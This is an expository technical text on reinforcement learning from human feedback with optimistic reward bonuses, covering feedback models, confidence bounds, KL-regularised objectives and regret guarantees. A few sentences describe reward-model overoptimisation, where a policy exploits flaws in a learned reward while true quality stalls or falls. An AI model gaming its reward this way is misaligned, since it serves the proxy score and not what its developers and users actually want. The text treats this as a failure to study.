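# Learning from Human Feedback by Repeatedly Optimising a Policy Against an Optimistic Reward Model

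## The learning problem and the repeated loop

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. The rules of chess or Go determine the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge examples of the program's behaviour, a statistical model learns to predict their judgements, and the program trains using those predictions as its reward. Developers of large language models use RLHF to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

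These algorithms repeat that procedure many times, but before each new round of training they raise the predicted reward wherever the judgements so far leave it uncertain. A program trained against the raised predictions tends to try behaviour that nobody has judged yet, which people can then judge. Under suitable assumptions, one can prove that little of this exploration is wasted.

### Episodes, trajectories and policies

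*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that has to fold a pile of clothes. It is hard to say what score each movement of the arm deserves, but easy to tell afterwards whether the robot folded the pile.

One attempt at the pile is an episode of H steps. At step h the robot is in some state s_h (the position of its arm, the way the clothes lie) and takes an action a_h. The next state then follows according to fixed probabilities that the robot does not know. The sequence of states and actions, τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H), is the trajectory. A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. In textbook reinforcement learning, every step earns its own reward, and a policy needs to consider only the current state. When the verdict is on the whole trajectory, the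 best next action may also depend on what happened earlier, so Chatterji and colleagues let the policy use the entire history of the episode.

Behind the verdicts stands a true reward r⋆(τ), a number for how good the trajectory is, which the algorithm never observes. The value of a policy is the reward it earns on average:

V(π) = E[r⋆(τ)], with τ produced by running π.

The average is over the randomness in the starting state, the actions and the environment. (Chatterji and colleagues define value slightly differently, as the probability that an episode ends in a "good" verdict.) π⋆ denotes the best available policy.

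A language model needs only a small part of this framework. The prompt x is the state, the whole response y is a single action, and the model is a policy π(y | x). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that many RLHF methods treat the problem as a contextual bandit, in which prompts arrive independently and the response to one does not affect the next.

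### Three kinds of label

The crudest feedback a person can give on a trajectory is to call it good or bad, as in the clothes-folding example. A rating carries more information. The experiments in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) use a scale from one to ten, while *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) discusses a coarser scale of "good", "okay" and "bad". A person can also compare two trajectories and pick the better one.

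Comparisons are the usual choice for language models. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. One reason to use comparisons is convenience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and found that in some domains people compared clips more easily than they scored them. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer.

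A label is evidence about the reward only if something connects the two. The feedback model is the assumed probability rule that does so. For good-or-bad labels Chatterji and colleagues assume

Pr(good | τ) = σ(r⋆(τ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at z = 0. For comparisons nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

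Pr(τ_1 preferred to τ_2) = exp(r⋆(τ_1)) / [exp(r⋆(τ_1)) + exp(r⋆(τ_2))] = σ(r⋆(τ_1) − r⋆(τ_2)).

Two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one trajectory's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 raises that to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

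The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the odds of any comparison. With prompts, the constant can differ for each prompt. The absolute level of the rewards therefore cannot be recovered from any number of comparisons, though it can be recovered from good-or-bad labels.

The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is large, which is doubtful. Christiano and colleagues adjusted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, regardless of the size of the gap.

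### The loop

With these pieces the procedure takes six steps. Let t count the rounds, from 1 to T.

1. Sample. The input is the current policy π_t. Running it yields a new trajectory, or two of them if the label is to be a comparison.
2. Label. A person receives the new trajectories and returns a verdict, a rating or a choice. The algorithm stores it with all the earlier ones.
3. Fit. The input is every label collected so far. The output is a reward model r_t, the function under which those labels would have been most probable. For comparisons this means maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the data.
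4. Add a bonus. The inputs are r_t and the record of which trajectories people have already judged. The output is an optimistic reward r_t + b_t, where the bonus b_t is large for trajectories unlike any in the record and shrinks as relevant labels accumulate.
5. Optimise. The input is the optimistic reward. The output is the policy π_{t+1} that scores best against it.
6. Repeat from step 1 with π_{t+1}.

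In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for language models that follows exactly these steps. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy. They also note that the method needs little change to work with noisy scores for single responses. The clothes-folding robot needs an addition to step 5, because its algorithm must also estimate how actions change the state, and it adds a further bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

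A row of slot machines, the field's standard toy problem, illustrates the bonus. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic rule, in which the gambler scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the gambler has played it, and then plays the machine with the highest total. The gambler may therefore choose a machine because it has paid well or because they have rarely played it. Quadrupling the number of plays halves the bonus, so the gambler soon plays a poor machine less often.

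Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are older than the theory. Christiano and colleagues ran them in 2017 as three parallel processes, one training the policy, one collecting comparisons and one refitting the reward, with no bonus in the reward. They used uncertainty to choose comparisons instead, training several reward models and sending people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this made the results worse, an early sign that seeking out uncertainty does not always help.

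### Why one batch of labels is not enough

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, observe that most RLHF systems collect labels once, fit the reward once, and optimise. This is simpler than repeating the loop, but the labels only cover what the old policy did. Suppose the robot's first policy produces only crumpled heaps, some flatter than others. People prefer the flatter heaps, so the fitted reward favours flatness. A policy that optimises this reward may spread every shirt flat on the table and fold none. No labelled trajectory looked like this, so the labels contain no evidence against it.

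*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that fitting a reward model on the starting policy's samples minimises its error on those samples. Once training has changed the policy, the reward model should instead minimise error on the new policy's samples, which generally requires a different function. This mismatch persists even with unlimited labels, so the procedure is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy. The usual symptom is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) lists the same failure among the known weaknesses of reward models trained on fixed data.

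Their argument depends on the true reward lying outside the class of functions one can fit, while most of the theory in this area assumes it lies inside. If it does lie inside, and the old policy gives every response some probability, unlimited old data would be enough to learn it. But labels are scarce. If a starting model writes a certain kind of answer once in a million responses, ten thousand comparisons will very probably contain no example of it, and the reward model's score for such answers will be a guess. The case for repeating the loop therefore holds under either assumption, for somewhat different reasons.

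Instead of collecting new labels, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to pairs that the new policy is more likely to produce. This beat standard RLHF in their experiments on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be very large once the policy has moved far. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. Learning the whole reward function thoroughly beforehand is also hard. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, note that without good existing data, gathering the samples for this means solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

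### Regret and guarantees

Trying unfamiliar things costs something, and regret measures the cost. It is the total shortfall against the best policy over all rounds:

Regret(T) = [V(π⋆) − V(π_1)] + … + [V(π⋆) − V(π_T)].

An algorithm that falls short by the same amount every round has regret proportional to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, for example as √T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

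Often one only wants a good policy at the end. Chen and colleagues show how to use a regret bound to find an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within ε of the best possible. If the expected regret over T rounds is at most C√T, a policy picked at random from the T policies has an expected shortfall of at most C/√T. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ, so the shortfall is at most C/(δ√T) with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting this bound equal to ε gives T = (C/(δε))² rounds. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many rounds, and the difficulty of the particular problem affects that number only through C.

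A "provable guarantee" in this literature is a bound that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, times a factor that depends polynomially on quantities such as the episode length and the numbers of states and actions. The δ covers bad luck, such as a run of misleading labels. It does not cover the possibility that an assumption is false. The usual assumptions are these:

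- People's labels follow the feedback model, its formula is known, and the same true reward lies behind every label from the first round to the last.
- The true reward belongs to the class of functions that step 3 can fit, a condition known as realisability.
- Rewards stay within a known range of width R_max.
- The feedback model's curve has a slope above some positive minimum over that range, so that a change in reward always changes the odds of a label.
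- The class of reward functions is simple enough that past labels constrain predictions about new trajectories.
- The optimisation in step 5 finds the best policy for the optimistic reward, or something close to it.

Without some of these assumptions, learning can fail. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link between reward and label is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even when there are only two candidates for the link. The same holds if the slope of the link can vanish. For example, a judge might always pick the better of two trajectories, where the three possible outcomes have rewards 0, m and 1. One policy always yields the middle outcome, while another yields the best or the worst with equal chance. The first policy is better only if m exceeds one half, but the judge's choices are the same either way. The theory therefore relies on noise in the judge's choices,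 because a perfectly consistent judge gives too little information to identify the better policy.

Realisability is the least plausible of the six assumptions for a language model. Wu and colleagues assume it, along with a finite class of reward functions, whereas Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward behind human judgements generally lies outside the class. The last assumption raises a computational problem. Chatterji and colleagues say that finding the optimistic policy may be difficult in their general setting, and they need extra conditions to make it tractable.

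### Staying near a reference model

Language-model training rarely maximises reward alone. It starts from a reference model π_ref, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers, and charges the new policy for moving away from it. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))],

with prompts x from a fixed distribution and responses y from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average over π's own responses of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would seldom write. The weight β sets the price, and some papers write η for 1/β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring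 answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues made the basis of their method:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). To see why, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to get r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this into the objective for a single prompt, and it becomes

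β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_r(· | x)).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique maximiser.

If the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1, the better response rises from 10% to about 23% at β = 1 and to 99.96% at β = 0.1. Li and Yan cite best values of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. At β = 0.02, a lead of one unit of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by e^50, so an error of that size in the reward model is enough to outweigh almost any preference of the reference model.

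Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every reward for the same prompt, but this constant cancels between the numerator and Z(x), so it does not affect which policy is best. Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response, so in practice developers approach the solution by gradual training. When the penalty is present, regret is defined as before but with J in place of V, and the comparison policy is the reference model reweighted using the true reward.

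## Estimating a reward and its uncertainty from labelled trajectories

The algorithm needs an estimate of every trajectory's reward and a bound on the estimate's error, from which it computes the bonus. Because this includes trajectories that nobody has labelled, it must assume something about how the rewards of different trajectories are related. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

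### Fitting the weights

The feature vector φ(τ) is a list of d numbers describing the trajectory. For the clothes-folding robot these could be the number of shirts folded, the number dropped and the time taken. If nobody can supply such a summary, there is a mechanical choice: one feature for every combination of step, state and action, equal to 1 if the robot took that action in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. That makes for long lists. Ten states, four actions and 50 steps already give 2,000 features. Chatterji and colleagues scale the vectors to length at most 1 and write

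r⋆(τ) = w⋆ · φ(τ),

where w⋆ is an unknown vector of weights whose length is at most a known number B. Every reward then lies between −B and B, and the chance of a good label is σ(w⋆ · φ(τ)).

Write y_q = 1 if episode q earned a good label and 0 if it earned a bad one. Before episode t, the estimate ŵ_t is the vector w that minimises

L_t(w) = −Σ_{q<t} [y_q log σ(w · φ(τ_q)) + (1 − y_q) log(1 − σ(w · φ(τ_q)))] + ‖w‖²/2.

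The sum is the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of people's labels under the weights w, so minimising it maximises the likelihood. The last term is a regulariser that penalises long weight vectors. Without it, the weights would grow to infinity if every label were good, because a higher score always makes good labels more probable. The whole expression is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, which standard numerical methods find.

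At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

Σ_{q<t} [y_q − σ(ŵ_t · φ(τ_q))] φ(τ_q) = ŵ_t.

Apart from the regulariser's contribution on the right, the fit makes the predicted number of good labels match the observed number for each feature. If there is a single feature, equal to 1 for every trajectory, and 8 out of 10 labels are good, an exact match needs a score of log 4, about 1.39, but the regulariser lowers the fitted score to 0.90. With 800 good labels out of 1,000, the fitted score is 1.38, so the regulariser has little effect when there is a lot of data.

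### How far off the estimate can be

The record of past trajectories is a d × d table of numbers, the design matrix:

Σ_t = κI + Σ_{q<t} φ(τ_q) φ(τ_q)ᵀ.

I is the identity matrix and κ is a constant that gets its own discussion below. For any direction u of length 1 in feature space, uᵀΣ_t u equals κ plus the sum of (u · φ(τ_q))² over past episodes. The matrix is therefore a tally of how strongly past trajectories pointed in each direction. The error bound uses its inverse:

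|σ(w⋆ · φ(τ)) − σ(ŵ_t · φ(τ))| ≤ √κ · γ_t · ‖φ(τ)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}, where ‖φ‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all trajectories and all rounds at once. The factor γ_t is the confidence radius, which grows only with the logarithm of t. The left side is the error in the probability of a good label, the quantity Chatterji and colleagues maximise, not the error in the raw score.

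The last factor makes some trajectories more uncertain than others. Suppose N past trajectories all had the same feature vector, of length 1. For a new trajectory with that vector, the factor is 1/√(κ + N), which shrinks with repetition much as the gambler's bonus did. For one with a perpendicular feature vector of the same length, the factor is 1/√κ, regardless of N. Most trajectories fall between these cases because they share only some features with past ones, and the least explored part of their features limits how small the bound can be. The factor depends only on features, so the algorithm can compute it before anyone labels the trajectory.

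The √κ comes from the curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss determines the weights precisely, because even a small change to them makes the fit much worse. At weights w the curvature of L_t is I + Σ σ′(w · φ(τ_q)) φ(τ_q) φ(τ_q)ᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. If every slope is at least 1/κ, this curvature is at least Σ_t/κ. Replacing the true curvature with this lower limit multiplies the bound by √κ. The design matrix starts from κI so that Σ_t/κ starts from I, as the curvature does.

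The bound is too loose to be useful numerically at any realistic scale. The formula for γ_t grows roughly as the cube of d times a logarithm. With ten features, B = 1, 10,000 episodes and δ = 5%, it comes to about 1.3 million. Even for a feature vector that all 10,000 trajectories shared, the bound on the error in a probability would be around 29,000, although that error can never exceed 1. The theory relies instead on how fast the bound shrinks and in which directions. Anyone who runs such an algorithm has to pick a much smaller multiplier by hand.

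### The curvature constant

The constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the scores the assumptions allow. The slope of the logistic function at z is 1/(e^z + e^(−z) + 2), so scores between −B and B give

κ = e^B + e^(−B) + 2.

| Score bound B | Chance of a good label at the top score | Slope there | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | about 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |

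Chatterji and colleagues state the simpler limit κ ≤ exp(B), which is too small. At B = 1 it gives 2.7, while the value calculated from the slope is 5.1. The difference is negligible by B = 10.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) explains why a flat slope makes rewards harder to estimate. When rewards are large, nearly every label is the same, so the labels do not separate a good action from a slightly better one. At the edge of the range, estimating a score to within a standard error of one half takes about 4κ labels, which is 20 when B = 1 and 88,000 when B = 10. The problem is worse for comparisons, because the logistic function is applied to the difference between two scores. If single scores run from −5 to 5, differences run from −10 to 10, and κ rises from 150 to 22,000.

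Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this if people give good-or-bad labels and the aim is to maximise the reward itself. They divide each episode into m equal segments and let people label every segment. If r_max is the largest reward for one step, any algorithm's regret contains a factor that is, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, exp(H·r_max/2m). This is essentially the square root of κ for one segment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, prove matching behaviour for rewards that are linear in features, with an additional factor of √m. For a total reward of up to 10 per episode, the product of the two factors is 148 with one label per episode, 17 with two and about 5 with ten, so shorter segments help a great deal but require more labels.

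It matters here that the goal is to maximise the reward itself, because mistakes in the flat region, though hard to detect, barely change the probability of a good label. A policy that scores 9 where 10 was possible loses a whole unit of reward but lowers that probability by less than 0.0001. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, note that research on logistic bandits, the one-step version of the problem, has removed κ from the leading term of the regret when regret is measured in lost probability. They believe that √κ has to stay when regret is measured in lost reward, and the lower bound of Du and colleagues supports them.

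### Totals over an episode

The exponential factor comes from the yes-or-no label and disappears if the feedback is a number on the same scale as the reward. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that each action in each state has a reward between 0 and 1, that a trajectory's reward is the sum over its steps, and that the learner sees only the noisy total at the end of the episode.

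Totals are enough to recover the separate rewards, provided the episodes mix the actions in different proportions. Suppose an episode with two folds and one smoothing movement totals 1.9, and an episode with one fold and two smoothing movements totals 1.4. Then a fold is worth 0.8 and a smoothing movement 0.3. With noise and many episodes, least squares does the same job. Let n_q be the vector counting how often episode q visited each pair of state and action, and G_q its total. The estimate is

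r̂ = (λI + Σ n_q n_qᵀ)⁻¹ Σ n_q G_q,

with λ a small positive regularisation constant. The matrix in brackets is again a design matrix, and with high probability the error of r̂, measured in that matrix, is at most about ½√(|S||A|H · log(…)) + √(λ|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. There is no κ, because an extra unit of reward moves the total by one unit wherever it occurs. If two actions always occur together under every policy, no set of totals can separate them, but then no policy's value depends on the split.

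When labels give the total reward for each segment, dividing the episode into more segments barely helps. Du and colleagues found this for small problems with a separate reward for each state-action pair. For linear rewards, the bounds of Liu, Wang and colleagues are of order d√(HT) regardless of the number of segments.

An additive reward also keeps planning as simple as in textbook reinforcement learning, but it cannot express everything a person might care about. For example, whether all the shirts are folded and whether the robot avoided undoing its own work are not sums over movements. The features of Chatterji and colleagues can describe such properties, which is one reason their policies use the history of the episode. In their formulation, the history can matter even when the score is additive, because the chance of a good label is the logistic function of a sum, which is not itself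 a sum. Du and colleagues avoid this dependence on history by using the labels only to infer the additive reward and then maximising that reward.

The weak point of the additive approach is that it demands a lot of the human judge. Efroni and colleagues need that person to report a total on a fixed numerical scale, with errors that average out to zero.

### Ratings on several levels

Ratings sit between a verdict and a total. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, let people rate a trajectory from 0 to K − 1 and give each level i its own weight vector w_i:

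Pr(rating i | τ) = exp(w_i · φ(τ)) / Σ_j exp(w_j · φ(τ)).

With K = 2, this is the logistic model. The weights come from maximum likelihood as before, and the estimated reward R̂(τ) is the average rating the fitted model predicts. The model has K times as many weights to learn, and it does not encode that a rating of 3 lies between 2 and 4.

Elahi and colleagues then add a bonus to make the estimate optimistic:

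min{R̂(τ) + c_n, K − 1}, with c_n = [4K·exp(4B) / (ζ·λ_min)] · √(C² log(4/δ) / 2n).

Here n is the number of episodes so far, ζ and C are constants that depend on B and K, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from past features, so it describes the least explored direction. The bonus c_n does not depend on the trajectory τ, so adding it does not change which trajectory is best. Although the algorithm is called optimistic, its bonus therefore does not favour unfamiliar trajectories. Only the cap at K − 1 can alter the ranking, by making the trajectories with the highest estimates tie. Early on, when c_n exceeds the whole rating scale, all trajectories tie and the optimistic reward cannot be used to choose between them.

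Adding the same vector to all K weight vectors leaves every probability in the model unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the weights in that direction. λ_min is therefore exactly zero and the bound is infinite, although Elahi and colleagues assume that λ_min is positive. Fixing one level's weights at zero would remove this particular degeneracy, but the constants would need reworking.

The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid where an agent collects coins and then walks to a goal. They replaced c_n with 10/√n, which, like c_n, is the same for all trajectories. The agent learned the task over 6,000 episodes, which is evidence for learning from ratings but little evidence for optimism. The natural fix would be a bonus that varies with the trajectory, like the design-matrix term of Chatterji and colleagues.

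### Confidence sets for general reward functions

A neural network that learns its own features has no fixed φ to put in a design matrix. Wang and colleagues use a method that works for any class ℛ of candidate reward functions. Compute the log-likelihood of all the labels under each candidate, find the best value, and keep every candidate that comes within a fixed margin of it:

B_t = {r in ℛ : log-likelihood of r ≥ best log-likelihood − margin}.

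The margin is a constant times log(|ℛ|T/δ), where |ℛ| is the number of candidates. This size comes from a bound on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability a wrong candidate r′ gives to the labels divided by the probability the true reward gives them. Averaged over labels generated by the true reward, the ratio is one, because the true probabilities cancel and those of r′ sum to one. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds |ℛ|T/δ with probability at most δ/(|ℛ|T). Summing over all candidates and rounds, the probability that any candidate's log-likelihood ever exceeds the true reward's by more than log(|ℛ|T/δ) is at most δ. The true reward therefore stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, provided it is in ℛ, which is the realisability assumption.

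For a million candidates, 10,000 rounds and δ = 5%, this logarithm is 26. Suppose a candidate predicts a 60% chance where the true chance is 73%. Each such label lowers its log-likelihood relative to the truth by about 0.04 on average, so it takes roughly 700 labels to remove it. A candidate that agrees with the truth on everything people have labelled so far is not removed, however wrong its scores are elsewhere.

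The uncertainty about a trajectory is then the gap between the highest and lowest rewards that the surviving candidates give it. With comparisons, we measure rewards relative to a fixed trajectory, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change the comparisons. For linear rewards, this agrees with the earlier description. If the set contains all weights w with ‖w − ŵ_t‖_{Σ_t} ≤ γ, the highest score it allows for τ is ŵ_t · φ(τ) + γ‖φ(τ)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}, which is the estimate plus a multiple of the same design-matrix term. The general version covers more reward classes but is harder to compute, because the candidates can't be listed when ℛ is a class of large networks.

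### Two cases where no number of labels is enough

All these bounds assume that the learner knows the link function, which turns a reward difference into a probability, and that the function's slope stays above zero. Wang and colleagues justify both assumptions with small examples in which the learner knows every comparison probability exactly but still cannot tell which action is best.

For the unknown link, take three outcomes. People prefer the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic link explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different link, which rises in a straight line with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and with slope 0.516 after that, explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let one action give the second outcome for certain, and let another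 give the first outcome with probability 0.61 and the third with probability 0.39. Under the logistic link the gamble is worth −0.024 and the safe action is better. Under the other link the gamble is worth +0.005 and is better. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, in which case both links would favour the safe action.)

The argument is sound, but the difference between the two links matters little in the example. They lead to different choices only when the probability of the first outcome is between 0.60 and 0.62, and the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one.

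The vanishing slope is the more serious problem. Labels from the perfectly consistent judge described earlier reveal only the order of the outcomes. With the rewards Wang and colleagues use, a 50-50 gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 0.25 more than the middle outcome under one fit and 0.25 less under another, so a wrong choice loses at least ten times as much reward as in the example with two links. In the earlier bounds, κ is infinite for this judge. A logistic judge with B = 10 comes close to this case, with κ at 22,000 in the table.

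*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that the ambiguity caused by an unknown link disappears when the comparisons are rich enough. The reward difference between outcomes one and three must equal the difference between one and two plus the difference between two and three. A false link can therefore fit the comparisons only if it stretches the differences in a way that preserves all such sums. With three outcomes there is only one sum to preserve, and an uneven stretch can preserve it. When differences of every size occur in overlapping triples, only an even stretch preserves every sum, so the reward is determined up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. The unknown scale doesn't matter if the developer fixes how far the new policy may move from the reference model, but it would matter if the developer fixed the penalty weight β instead.

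Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, instead ask people to compare a batch of D trajectories from the current policy with a batch from a slightly altered policy. The algorithm uses only which policy wins most of these comparisons. The average reward of a large batch is close to the policy's value, so the majority favours the better policy under any increasing link that treats the two sides alike. Some error remains, because policies whose values differ by less than roughly H/√D may be indistinguishable. In the three-outcome example, a batch would need more than 2,000 trajectories before the noise in its average was as small as the gap between the two actions, which is more than a person can average. Zhang and Ying say that small batches are preferable for human judges. Their guarantee is also weaker, since the algorithm is only guaranteed to find a policy that no small change improves,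 up to the remaining error.

Assuming a different link from the one people follow is a separate problem from not knowing the link, and it belongs with the other failures of human feedback.

### Updating the estimate one label at a time

Each round adds one label, and maximum likelihood then requires the algorithm to solve the minimisation again over all the labels collected so far. Over T rounds, the total computation grows as T² log T, and the algorithm must store all the data.

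Li and colleagues replace the refit by a single correction. Their labels are comparisons, so let z be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, y = 1 if the first response won, and θ_t the current weights. The update is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − s · M_t⁻¹ · [σ(z · θ_t) − y] · z,

followed by a move to the nearest permitted weights if the result is too long. The number s is a step size. The term in square brackets is the prediction error. If the model gave the winner a 90% chance the error is a tenth, and if it gave the winner 10% the error is nine tenths and the weights move nine times as far. Old labels enter only through M_t, a version of the design matrix in which each past pair counts in proportion to the slope of the logistic function at its estimated score difference. Once the update is done the algorithm can discard the label. The total work grows in proportion to T,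 and the storage does not grow at all.

Weighting by the slope also improves the dependence on κ. Earlier analyses of comparison data treated every label as if it were as uninformative as the worst possible one, which gave an error of order κ√d. M_t weights each label by how informative it is, and the worst-case slope enters only when one converts the result back to the ordinary design matrix. The error is then of order √(κd), which is 12 times smaller for κ = 150 and about 148 times smaller for κ = 22,000. This improvement is over the earlier comparison results, since the bound of Chatterji and colleagues, which concerns probabilities, already had √κ.

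Li and colleagues tested the update on a reward model built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model by Meta, using 4,096 features from its last layer. The method chose 6,400 labelled pairs by their uncertainty. After 1,489 seconds of training, it predicted preferences on held-out pairs with 70.4% accuracy. Maximum likelihood with the same kind of selection took 4,982 seconds and reached 69.8%. The difference in accuracy is about the size of the variation between runs.

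Even here the matrix was too big to handle directly. It has nearly 17 million entries for 4,096 features, so Li and colleagues approximated its effect without constructing it. Their proof also assumes that the features are fixed. If training also changes the network's inner layers, φ changes too, and M_t then describes features that the network no longer computes.

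## Choosing a policy against the optimistic reward

Suppose a learner can produce either of two trajectories, A and B. People have judged A 20 times and called it good 12 times. They have judged B once and called it bad. B is better, with an 80% chance of a good label against 60% for A. Under greedy sampling, the learner picks the trajectory with the higher fitted reward, which is A, at 0.60 against 0 for B. It never tries B again, because further trials change only A's average, which cannot fall to 0 with 12 good labels on record.

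The learner now adds a bonus of 1/√n to each average, where n is the number of trials. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0 + 1.00 = 1.00, so the learner tries B. If the new label is good, B rises to 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21 and the learner tries it again. If the label is bad, B drops to 0.71 and the learner goes back to A, whose bonus shrinks with every further trial. If A's average stays at 0.60, its score falls below 0.71 once it has had about 88 trials in total, and the learner tries B again.

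This simple bonus can still fail. Three bad labels in a row leave B with a total of 0.58, and the learner never chooses B again if A's average stays at 0.60. After the first bad label, the chance of two more is 4%. Algorithms with guarantees therefore multiply the bonus by a factor that, like the confidence radius γ_t, grows slowly with the number of rounds, so that an option's total keeps rising while it goes unchosen.

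### Optimism about the reward and about the environment

The learner in this example picks a trajectory directly, but the clothes-folding robot can only pick a policy, and the resulting trajectory also depends on how the clothes fall. Chatterji and colleagues therefore make their algorithm optimistic about two unknowns, the reward and the environment's probabilities.

For the reward, the algorithm fits the weights ŵ_t and adds the error bound from the previous section:

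R_t(τ) = min{σ(ŵ_t · φ(τ)) + √κ · γ_t · ‖φ(τ)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}, 1}.

The cap at 1 is there because R_t stands for the chance of a good label. For the environment, the algorithm counts how often each next state followed each action, and uses these frequencies as its estimated probabilities. If N_t(s, a) is the number of times the robot has taken action a in state s, the bonus for doing so again is

ξ_t(s, a) = min{2, 4√(ℓ/N_t(s, a))},

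where ℓ is a logarithmic factor. An action that the robot has never tried in a state gets the full bonus of 2, and the algorithm guesses that every next state is equally likely. The new policy is the one that maximises

E[R_t(τ) + ξ_t(s_1, a_1) + … + ξ_t(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})],

with the average taken over trajectories from the estimated environment. The last action earns no ξ because no state follows it. In the very first episode the robot acts at random. After each episode the algorithm adds the new trajectory to the design matrix and the transition counts, adds the label to the data, and starts again.

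The bonuses ξ compensate for planning with the wrong probabilities. With high probability, a policy's average reward in the real environment is at most its average in the estimated environment plus its expected total of ξ. The maximised value is therefore at least the true value of the best policy, and the regret proof starts from this inequality.

As with the reward bonus, the constants are far too large to use. The factor ℓ has to cover every possible history of an episode. With ten states, four actions, 50 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 5%, ℓ is about 580, so ξ stays at its maximum until the robot has taken the same action in the same state about 2,300 times. The bonuses can add up to 98 in one episode, while R_t never exceeds 1. A robot that followed the formula would spend most of its 10,000 episodes evening out how often it tries each action in each state, and would almost ignore the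 labels.

### Bonuses, joint maximisation and random draws

Instead of adding a bonus to each trajectory, an algorithm can choose the policy and the reward function together. It searches over all policies and all rewards r in the confidence set B_t for the pair with the highest value:

max over π, and over r in B_t, of E[r(τ)], with τ produced by running π.

Some language-model methods, covered later, turn this joint problem into a single training loss.

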